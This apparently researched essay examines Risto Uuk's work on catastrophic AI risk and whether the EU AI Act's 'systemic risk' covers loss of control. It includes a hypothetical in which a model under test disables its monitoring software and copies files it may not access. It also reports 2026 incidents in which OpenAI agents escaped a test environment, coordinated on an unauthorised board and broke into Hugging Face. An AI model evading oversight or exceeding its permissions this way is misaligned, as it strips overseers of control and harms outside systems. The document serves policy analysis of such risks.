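# Risto Uuk on catastrophic AI risk in EU policy

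## Risto Uuk, the AI Act and the words he uses for extreme risk

Risto Uuk is an Estonian policy researcher who works in Brussels on the European Union's rules for artificial intelligence. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He argues that EU law, which developed to address unsafe products and rights violations, should also deal with catastrophic risks from AI. A catastrophic risk here is a risk of harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction. Such harm could come from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Existential risk is a narrower term that mostly refers to extinction.

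The Future of Life Institute, Risto Uuk's employer, credits him in its staff profile *Risto Uuk* with helping to shape the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose AI and systemic risk. He is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, where, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*, he studies how to assess and mitigate systemic risks from general-purpose AI. He sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board, under the prime minister, and every two weeks he sends out the EU AI Act Newsletter, which has over 50,000 subscribers. In October 2025 Uuk announced on Bluesky that he and Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher at KU Leuven, were writing a book for the publisher Wiley under the working title *The AI Safety Endgame*. The Institute now lists the forthcoming book as *The AI Endgame*.

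In a 2025 podcast interview, The Creative Process' *AI & The Future of Life with Risto Uuk*, Uuk described dropping out of a business degree, working for more than five years as a personal trainer, and trying out animal welfare, global poverty and climate change before he settled on AI. He was also active in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often treat existential risk as a top priority. On the movement's forum, he mentioned that he was studying existential risks, and what the EU could do about them, for the Foresight Centre, the Estonian parliament's think-tank. The study covered AI, engineered pandemics and climate change.

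### How the AI Act sorts risk

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, three years after the European Commission, its executive arm, proposed it. The Commission's public guide, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The newest ban, on apps that generate non-consensual intimate images, takes effect in December 2026. The next level covers "high-risk" uses, which can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights (the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination). These uses include software that sorts CVs, marks exams, scores loan applicants or helps to steer a surgical robot. Some other uses carry only a duty of transparency, and most carry almost no duties. In 2021 the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

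The procedures behind these levels come from product-safety law. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal of December 2023, explains that the company that puts an AI system on the market has roughly the position of a manufacturer. It must identify the system's risks, apply controls, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Technical standards set out how to show compliance, and a compliant system carries the CE mark, as electrical appliances do. Ian Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, argues that product safety is the real substance of the law and that the language of fundamental rights is mostly decoration. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, treat the law as a true hybrid of product-safety and fundamental-rights law, but one that can fail if it ignores how differently the two work.

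None of this originally applied to the companies that build the underlying models. The 2021 proposal called only for them to cooperate with whoever turned a model into a product. The member states settled their version in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. It went a little further, but a model maker could still avoid its requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The final law has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products by other firms. Every provider of such a model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks,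 report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others on grounds such as their capabilities or number of users.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models and has had enforcement powers over them since August 2026. The Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, is voluntary and shows providers one way to comply.

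### Why a catastrophe fits badly

The CV sorter has a maker, a stated purpose and a rejected applicant who can complain. The maker can test it for discrimination in that one use, a standards body can specify which tests count, and an authority can pull it from the market if it fails.

A general-purpose model that gives someone real help in making a pathogen could underlie thousands of products, none of which is a weapons tool. Each downstream firm could check its own product against that product's purpose and correctly find nothing wrong. There is also no applicant, so nobody in particular has a grievance before the harm occurs, and compensation may be irrelevant afterwards. The judgement about leftover risk changes too, because the provider makes it while the general public bears the consequences.

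The timing of oversight is another difficulty. Gauci contrasts product-safety regimes, where oversight largely begins once a product is on the market, with EU environmental law, which requires an assessment before a developer gets consent to build. Oversight after release works for a defective toaster because the maker can recall it, but by definition nobody can recall an AI system that has escaped human control.

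The misfit is partial. A safety component in a power grid is already high-risk under the Act, and its failure could hurt a great many people. But that component has a maker and a purpose, while *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that systemic risks are not tied to a single use case.

Uuk made a version of this argument about a much more ordinary harm, before the law had any such category. In an op-ed he described on the forum, he and at least one co-author asked EU policymakers to widen the Act's definition of manipulation to cover harm to society as well as psychological and physical harm to individuals. A manipulation campaign could damage an election even if no individual voter could prove an injury.

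In Brussels, Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, focuses largely on making AI regulation work in practice. Its *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024), which the policy team issued without individual signatures, warns of "possibly catastrophic risks" once, near the start, and then makes seven administrative recommendations. The Institute wanted competitive salaries at the AI Office, clear guidance, a place for civil society in drafting the codes of practice, and a revived directive on AI liability, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. It also wanted more money for the AI Office, which was reportedly due to get €12.76 million in 2025, and compared this with the European Medicines Agency's 2024 budget of €478.5 million.

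### What he calls the risk, and to whom

On 31 January 2022, Uuk and Mark Brakel, the Institute's director of European policy, invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two then made up the Institute's entire EU team. They named two priorities for Europe, to regulate lethal autonomous weapons and to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence".

The Future of Life Institute also runs a public website about the AI Act, and its *About us* page repeats much of the forum post word for word. The weapons priority is the same, but the other priority is now to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence", wording that also appears in the description of Uuk's *EU AI Act Newsletter* in its audio edition. No other pair of texts can be compared so closely, and the change does look like softening for a Brussels readership. However,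 the website gives a later job title for Brakel than the forum post does, so the passage of time may explain the change as much as the audience does. The softening is also limited, since the page still uses the phrase "large-scale, extreme risks" and gives the Institute's Twitter handle, FLIxrisk, which contains the usual shorthand for existential risk.

By 2025 Uuk's preferred term was "systemic risk". In *Artificial Intelligence in Economic and Financial Policy Making*, a lecture to economists on 22 April, Uuk (2025) used the heading "AGI Poses Systemic Risks". AGI, artificial general intelligence, would match or exceed people at virtually all tasks. Under that heading he covered labour markets and inequality, including the possibility that machines could become perfect substitutes for human workers at every skill level. The next slide listed risks beyond the economy, starting with loss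 of control and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, followed by manipulation, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the text of the slides.

He then gave an argument with four premises. The first is that society will adopt AI widely in critical systems such as finance, healthcare and infrastructure. The second is that societies managed by humans have already increased large risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The third is that a society managed by AI may face greater risks because of autonomous errors, unforeseen vulnerabilities, and a high degree of centralisation and connection. The fourth is that combined failures can then grow to a systemic scale. This resembles the idea of systemic risk in finance, where a whole system collapses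 through linked failures. The argument is easier to accept because it doesn't assume that AI will rebel, but it depends almost entirely on the third premise. AI might also make some critical systems safer, and the other premises don't rule that out. Uuk's conclusion is suitably modest, since he says only that AI "could" pose systemic risks in this way.

For other audiences he changed the emphasis again. In July 2025 he and Laura Caroli, a former adviser in the European Parliament, published *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), which defended the Act's timetable against companies that wanted a two-year pause. They wrote about legal certainty, fairness to firms that had prepared early, and public opinion, and did not mention catastrophe. He was blunter later that year in the Creative Process interview, for a podcast about arts and society. Describing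 the Institute's mission, he spoke of extreme risks "all the way to existential or extinction risk" and named mass surveillance alongside extinction among the futures to avoid.

On 23 February 2026, Uuk spoke at an event in the European Parliament. *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes the event. It was published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the members that the world was on course for a loss of control, and gave figures for the risk of extinction. The report quotes Uuk only on jobs. He said that managerial skills would no longer be required in four years, and added, "Maybe we shouldn't be creating this risk in the first place." PauseAI had good reason to print any remark he made about extinction, but its report is short and the meeting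 was long, so it may have left one out.

### Translation or a broader concern

Uuk's lists suggest that he worries about more than AI destroying or disempowering humanity. They include non-human welfare, which is a separate concern from extinction, and someone who cared only about extinction would gain little by putting it on a slide for economists. The website sentence and the op-ed, however, fit well enough with the explanation that he has a single worry and puts it in whatever terms each audience will accept.

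Uuk also uses the word "existential" in public, where any official can read it. On 25 November 2025 he announced a new paper on Bluesky with the question "Why do some experts dismiss AI existential risk?" A month earlier he had reposted a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it can be made safely. Thirteen days after announcing the paper, he gave an online university seminar. Its abstract, Politecnico di Torino's *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, includes environmental damage, structural discrimination and governance failures among the systemic risks. He used both terms in the same period, and his choice seems to have depended on the topic at least as much as on the audience.

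The alternative is that Uuk is concerned about a broad range of risks, with extinction at the extreme end. He described his concern that way on the podcast. It also fits what he told effective altruists in 2022, who were the readers who least needed reassurance. He saw no "very big gap" in practice between his team and people who worked on bias and discrimination, because more general systems could make those problems worse as well. Someone with a narrower concern might say the same to win allies, so the remark doesn't settle the question, but together with the lists it makes the broad reading the better one. The broad reading doesn't explain why economists heard about jobs first and loss of control second. That order was adjusted to the audience, as most lecturers do.

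Part of the shift in Uuk's wording since 2022 comes from a change in the AI Act. The term "systemic risk" entered the Act only with the deal of December 2023, so he could not have borrowed it from the law in January 2022. He has since made systemic risk the subject of his doctorate.

It is harder to tell how he weighs the risks against each other. His slide for the economists gives loss of control and fundamental rights violations a bullet point each. The 2022 post comes closest to a ranking, but it has two authors and sets out the Institute's priorities. Uuk does not say in any of these texts which risk an official with a small staff should check first.

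## Whether "systemic risk" in the AI Act covers catastrophe and loss of control

The AI Office would have to start from the legal definition of systemic risk, which contains neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". Uuk's case therefore depends on how broadly that definition can be read. It is broad enough to cover catastrophe and loss of control from a powerful model on sale in Europe, but it is uncertain whether it covers a model that its developer never releases.

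### The wording of Article 3(65)

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines "risk" as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The definition sets no upper limit on severity, so a very unlikely disaster can count if it would be bad enough. Article 3(65) adds the conditions that make a risk systemic.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This condition helps Uuk's case because skill at designing pathogens or evading a monitor becomes more dangerous as models improve, whereas much simpler software was already discriminating against people in the 2010s. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) say large-scale discrimination should count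 as systemic whichever model causes it, but they concede that this is very difficult to argue from the Act's wording.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the market requirement comes from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market, and they object that harm to dignity or democracy is hard to express as a market effect. A catastrophe doesn't have that problem, since a disaster that killed thousands of Europeans would disrupt the market. "Reasonably foreseeable" is harder to satisfy, because someone who regards loss of control as science fiction could argue that nobody can reasonably foresee it and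 that it is therefore not a systemic risk.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the maker of the model, through the firms that build on it, to the people who use their products. A model that gives weapons advice through many products clearly meets this condition. A model that copies itself onto other people's servers also spreads, but not from supplier to customer. The best argument that loss of control still qualifies is that "can be" only requires the risk to be able to spread along the chain, and a model prone to escaping control would carry that tendency into every product built on it.

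### What Recital 110 adds

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. Recital 110 largely answers the objection about foreseeability. It lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence also lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy, and it doesn't rank the risks.

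The largest harm in the recital is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is far smaller than a harm to all of humanity. However, the recital's list of systemic risks is explicitly open-ended, so the phrase doesn't limit the definition to harms of that scale.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that lawmakers borrowed the vocabulary of AI safety research without engaging with its basic concepts, such as alignment and control. The recital mentions both but explains neither, so it gives companies little help in deciding when a model is out of control. However, the European Commission's introduction to its guidelines for model providers explicitly includes "risks related to loss of control over the model" among systemic risks.

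A court ruling on the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, supports the same conclusion. That law also uses the term "systemic risks", and the EU's Court of Justice first interpreted it in a 2025 case brought by Amazon. According to Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the court treated these as large-scale risks to society and rejected the analogy with finance. The ruling doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, but it weakens the argument that a systemic risk has to involve linked failures, as in a banking crisis.

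### The compute threshold and the four risks in the Code

The European Commission's *Article 51* allows a model to be placed in the systemic-risk group based on tests and benchmarks of its capabilities, the presumption at 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the Commission. *Recital 111* explains that lawmakers chose a threshold that doesn't directly measure danger because developers can count operations before release, while the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only afterward. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

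A provider can rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, estimates that around 25 models exceed the threshold, but doubts that it measures the right thing. A smaller model inside critical infrastructure might be more dangerous than a larger one outside it. Developers can also make a model more capable by moving computation from training to use, where it doesn't count towards the threshold. The Commission can partly address these problems, since it has the power to designate smaller models and must update the threshold when necessary. The threshold was still 10^25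 after lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026.

The phrase "most advanced" also causes problems. If it refers to whichever models currently lead, a model could leave the group merely because a competitor released a better one, even though the first model could help someone make a pathogen just as well as before. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a fairly stable standard, such as the level of the most advanced models when the Act entered into force in August 2024, but they acknowledge that the AI Office rejects a fixed level of capability in its guidelines.

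The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more definite about which risks count. Every company that signs its safety and security chapter must assess four:

- CBRN: helping people to cause attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials, for example by making them easier to acquire.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
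- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide which of these their model poses. That difference caused a dispute during drafting in 2025.

For signatories to the Code, then, loss of control is a systemic risk, however a sceptic reads Article 3(65). But the Code is voluntary, so it can't settle the matter for everyone. Uuk (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that Meta declined to sign it, while xAI signed only the chapter that contains the four risks. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but could in principle dispute what the definition covers.

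### A model that evades oversight before release

Suppose a company trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and tests it on its own computers before anyone outside the company has used it. During one test, the model switches off the software that monitors it and copies files it has no permission to access. An engineer notices and stops the run.

This event is at least an early sign of what the Code calls loss of control. The Code lists evading human oversight and knowing when a test is under way among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. The event is probably not a "serious incident" under the Act, because that requires an outcome such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, but it could be a "near miss" under the Code.

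Article 3(65) fits less well. The risk does come from advanced capabilities, but the model has no reach in the Union market, so the impact would have to come from foreseeable harm, such as what the model might do if it got out. There is also no value chain yet. The risk can spread down the chain later if the company plans to sell the model, but otherwise the company is the only one in it.

These questions may never arise, because on the plainest reading the Act does not apply on the day the engineer stops the run. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its current form in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), goes further and excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act altogether.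 Tests in real-world conditions are an exception, but the Act defines those as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

Other provisions support the opposite reading. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The duty to notify can begin before training ends. The European Commission also considers that, if it rejects a provider's arguments against classification, the systemic-risk duties apply from when the model meets the threshold, which may be months before release. Signatories of the Code promise lighter evaluations throughout development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

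These provisions make most sense together if a planned release triggers the duties and the company must then account for what it learned in testing. The engineer's report would have to go into the assessment. Awkwardly, a company that cancelled the release because the test alarmed it could keep using the model itself and have fewer duties to the Commission than if it had gone ahead.

### The 2026 debate about models kept in-house

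The legal question of whether the AI Act covers models used only internally predates 2026 but became more urgent that July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that OpenAI's own report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that had not been released outside the company. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is exempt from the Act because they keep it in-house.

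The Act may cover some unreleased models because the European Commission's guidelines read "placing on the market" to include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Act might well apply to a developer whose unreleased model writes the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. A developer who uses the model only for research on its successor has a better argument that the Act doesn't apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

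Another route is "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. In the European Commission's text, the phrase applies to AI systems, not to models on their own, and the use must be in the Union. An internal coding assistant built on the model would be a system, but it would probably not qualify if everyone who used it worked in California.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, finds several ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment. Under these readings, the Act would exempt only models and systems developed and deployed for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The word "sole" makes this exemption narrow, since a model also used for the company's accounting would not qualify. Apollo still calls the issue an open question. Andrš's advice is sensible for a company's lawyers, who have to plan for the possibility that the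 Act applies, but less useful to a regulator who needs to show that it does.

This uncertainty matters more for loss of control than for weapons, because a model can escape its developer's oversight before it is released. An unreleased model can help a terrorist only if someone steals it or it leaks.

### What the taxonomy can show

In November 2024, Uuk, Gutierrez and six colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of how academics describe systemic risks from AI. They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check thoroughly, and 86 of these were included in the review.

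From these the team drew up 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. The alphabetical list of categories begins with "Control", which covers misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI, and also includes discrimination, fundamental rights, democracy, the environment and warfare. The sources range from deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share human goals during development but behaves dangerously once in use, to business models that depend on advertising.

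The taxonomy is weak evidence that the Act covers loss of control. The search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" as well as "systemic risk", so a paper about human extinction could be included even if its author never called extinction systemic. The team took these terms partly from the Act and partly from a preliminary reading of eight main papers, one of them by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They then used the Act's definitions and examples to organise what they found. A search designed this way was very likely to find control risks, so finding them doesn't show that the legal term includes them.

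The co-authors acknowledge other limits. They take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible or important. Many of the documents they reviewed had not been peer reviewed, and the categories came from a rapid review, with thorough coding still to follow. They called the paper a first version and promised a refined one. In September 2025, a paper by Hacker and colleagues still cited the 2024 version, although Atoosa Kasirzadeh had co-written both papers. Carey describes the 2024 paper as a taxonomy of systemic risk "in the AI Act" with "thirteen potential causes", but the thirteen items are categories of harm, and the paper surveys academic writing rather than interpreting the law.

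Uuk and colleagues conclude in the paper that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event. This is awkward for Uuk, because an engineered pandemic could do most of its damage within months. Anyone who cites the paper in support of covering sudden disasters is relying on the exceptions that "usually" allows. The Code fits sudden catastrophe better, because it lists speed among the features that contribute to a risk being systemic. Loss of control could also be gradual, if institutions hand one decision after another to AI until they can't take them back, which is close to the argument Uuk gave economists in 2025.

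### Whether lawmakers adapted or panicked

Uuk disagrees with one of the Act's main drafters about how the definition came to be worded so awkwardly. In his July 2026 essay, he rejects the story that ChatGPT surprised lawmakers and exposed an obsolete law. The Future of Life Institute and others had warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, raised the idea of separate treatment that November, and the French presidency developed it in 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed tiered duties for the underlying models, and the December deal combined the positions. In Uuk's account, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore", and the institutions adapted. His essay gives large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as examples of systemic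 risk, but doesn't mention loss of control.

Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting of the AI Act inside the Commission. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent blog post highly critical of the Act, reports an interview he gave to the Swiss newspaper NZZ in September 2025. Mazzini described "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT appeared, and said that everyone was keen to pass a law fast. He now doubts whether lawmakers should regulate AI as a technology at all. The post mentions the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as part of the same atmosphere. If that is right, the Institute, which employs Uuk, helped to create the pressure that Mazzini complains about.

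Both men have a stake in the story, since Uuk's institute was among those that gave the early warning and Mazzini wrote the draft that others then changed. Their accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Uuk's dates show that lawmakers were working on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but not that they were working on systemic risk. The member states' 2022 text still had its terms-of-service loophole. Stricter duties for the most capable models came only in 2023, and Uuk accepts that the urgency created by ChatGPT shaped that stage. Mazzini's explanation therefore fits the dates better for the part of the law that deals with catastrophe. That haste may help explain why lawmakers defined the danger so loosely, though it doesn't make the provisions wrong.

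Carey thinks the looseness of the definition is the central problem. In his view, the term "systemic risk" turns ignorance about what these models might do into a legal category. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as whatever the best models can do, which gives a company little idea of what harm it has to prevent. Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and those for products. The maker of a risky model has heavy duties, while a firm that builds a general-purpose product on it owes little beyond transparency unless the product has a high-risk use. Hacker and colleagues also complain of ambiguity, but their main objection is that the definition is too narrow, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models and to the market. A wider definition would add discrimination and environmental damage without removing catastrophe, so their criticism does not undermine Uuk's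 reading.

Carey's objection is more serious, particularly his claim that the companies end up deciding what systemic risk means. He wrote before the Code was final, and the final version answers part of his objection because every signatory must include loss of control and CBRN among the risks it assesses. But signatories still write their own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, which they propose to the AI Office.

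## The safety measures Uuk supports and their enforcement

If companies can propose their own limits on risk, their other obligations matter a lot. Uuk's main evidence on which measures would help comes from a survey he led in August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which safety measures would reduce four kinds of risk. Three of the six co-authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute. The answers are expert opinion from that time, and the co-authors call for evidence on whether the measures work in practice.

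### What the experts rated

The team gathered candidate measures from research papers, company policies and government documents, relying partly on its own judgement about which mattered. Fifteen attendees at a Center for Human-Compatible AI conference in California rated an early list of 37. After holding a workshop there in June 2024, the team cut the list to 27. The people it consulted were AI safety experts, so the list may favour their concerns.

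The team then invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN or discrimination. A quarter of them completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish it. Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would reduce disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they would combine, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits.

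The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most. The last column gives the closest requirement in the Code of Practice.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would help | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Companies report serious incidents to the AI Office within set deadlines |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Companies assess each systemic risk fully before release |
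| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Companies promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against staff |
| Risk thresholds from an outside body | 51–78% | Companies set their own |

The Code comes close to the survey on the first two measures. It is weaker on audits, because a company can skip outside evaluators if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The biggest difference is over thresholds. In the survey's version, a regulator or standards body would set them instead of the company, and the company would have to be ready to halt development as soon as a model crossed one. Respondents were also most divided on this measure, since for at least one of the four risks barely half of them thought it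 would help.

The survey and the Code may resemble each other because both reflect where the industry was heading, rather than because the survey shaped the Code. Leading companies had already promised several of these measures to the White House, and again at a summit in Seoul in 2024. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, was involved in the Code, but the paper describes that role as entirely unrelated.

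### The same measures for bias and for weapons

The survey helps Uuk's case because respondents rated the same measures useful against both bias and weapons. An official with a small staff can use one reporting channel for both discrimination and pathogens, and a lawmaker who cares only about discrimination can still vote for a rule that also helps against pathogens. This is a practical reason to include catastrophic risk in a law about safety and rights, even if people disagree about which danger is worse.

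An audit for bias compares how a model treats different groups of people, while an audit for weapons risks needs biologists and a secure place to test. Some respondents doubted that audits would catch biases or slowly developing risks, and thought safety drills were better suited to sudden emergencies. The percentages show how many respondents expected a measure to help, not how much help they expected. All 76 respondents rated all four risks, but only about 12 of them were specialists in CBRN risks.

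The survey is much less useful for Uuk's case about losing control of AI, because loss of control was not among the four risks. The team took its categories from the AI Act, whose Recital 110 also mentions problems of control, so it could have added loss of control as a fifth. AI safety specialists, the largest group of respondents at 38%, could have answered questions about it. Incident reporting would probably help with loss of control. It is less clear whether audits and risk assessments done just before release would help, since a model may escape while the company is still testing it.

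Few respondents would have to carry out the measures themselves. Only six (7.9%) came from industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. This weakens the finding that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible. The team appears to have reached that figure by counting everyone who did not tick "not feasible", and only 24 respondents commented on feasibility. The paper's list of measures also mistakenly gives "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" the same description, word for word. Safety cases (a developer's structured argument that a model is safe) scored fairly low, but if respondents saw that description, the score is weak evidence of their views on safety cases.

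The team also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Several respondents objected that these were big "ifs". The survey did not cover costs, and the co-authors warn that agreeing a measure would be effective is not the same as endorsing it. They nevertheless recommend eight measures, including the five in the table, and conclude that regulation should make audits and incident reporting compulsory. These recommendations go further than the respondents did, since they agreed only that the measures would be effective under the survey's assumptions.

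### The case against delay

By the summer of 2025 companies were disputing when the rules should start. On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A few days earlier, 33 startup founders and investors had complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form.

Caroli and Uuk replied on Tech Policy Press on 10 July, hours before the Commission released the Code. Their best argument was that the binding duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, not in the voluntary Code, so an unfinished Code was no reason to suspend the law. This is correct, but it would not have been much help to a company with three weeks left before the deadline to work out what it had to do. Lawmakers had deliberately made the Act's duties broad, as interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*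 explains, and the Code was supposed to fill in the detail.

Caroli and Uuk also argued that the rules mostly reflected what companies already did. Many developers had published safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. This is a good argument against a pause, but it is slightly awkward for a safety advocate, because if the Code mostly records existing practice, its main benefit is that a regulator can check whether companies keep it up. Caroli and Uuk seem aware of this, since they complained that the drafters had already weakened the Code substantially and had held workshops that only model providers could attend. The article discloses that the Future of Life Institute had taken part in the drafting.

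The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Prighter's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming on 4 July 2025 that the high-risk rules would start in August 2026. One of their main duties requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the new date for this duty as 2 December 2027. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI therefore has about another year, while the makers of the most powerful models already face fines. A New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* attributes the Act's slow implementation to fears about competitiveness, which counts against citing these dates as evidence that catastrophic risk crowds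 out ordinary harms.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

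The Commission first used its powers in late August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. These questions overlap with the measures the experts had favoured two years earlier. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

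In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had already provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November, as Uuk reported in his newsletter, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

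On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers testing at all. The same problem arises with models kept in-house.

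Uuk reported in early October that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, had called enforcement "not on the level" he would like and considered the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-changing field. The formal requests about the incidents became public after Voss made these remarks, so the Commission has since answered part of his criticism. But five months after the Hugging Face breach, it had still not opened formal proceedings. Some of the delay comes from the law, because a regulator unsure whether it has authority over testing has good reason to collect facts first.

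The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July. The survey's respondents had to imagine a competent regulator, but even 36 competent people cannot closely check every claim that the largest AI companies make about their own models. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

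### What Uuk recommends and what he reports

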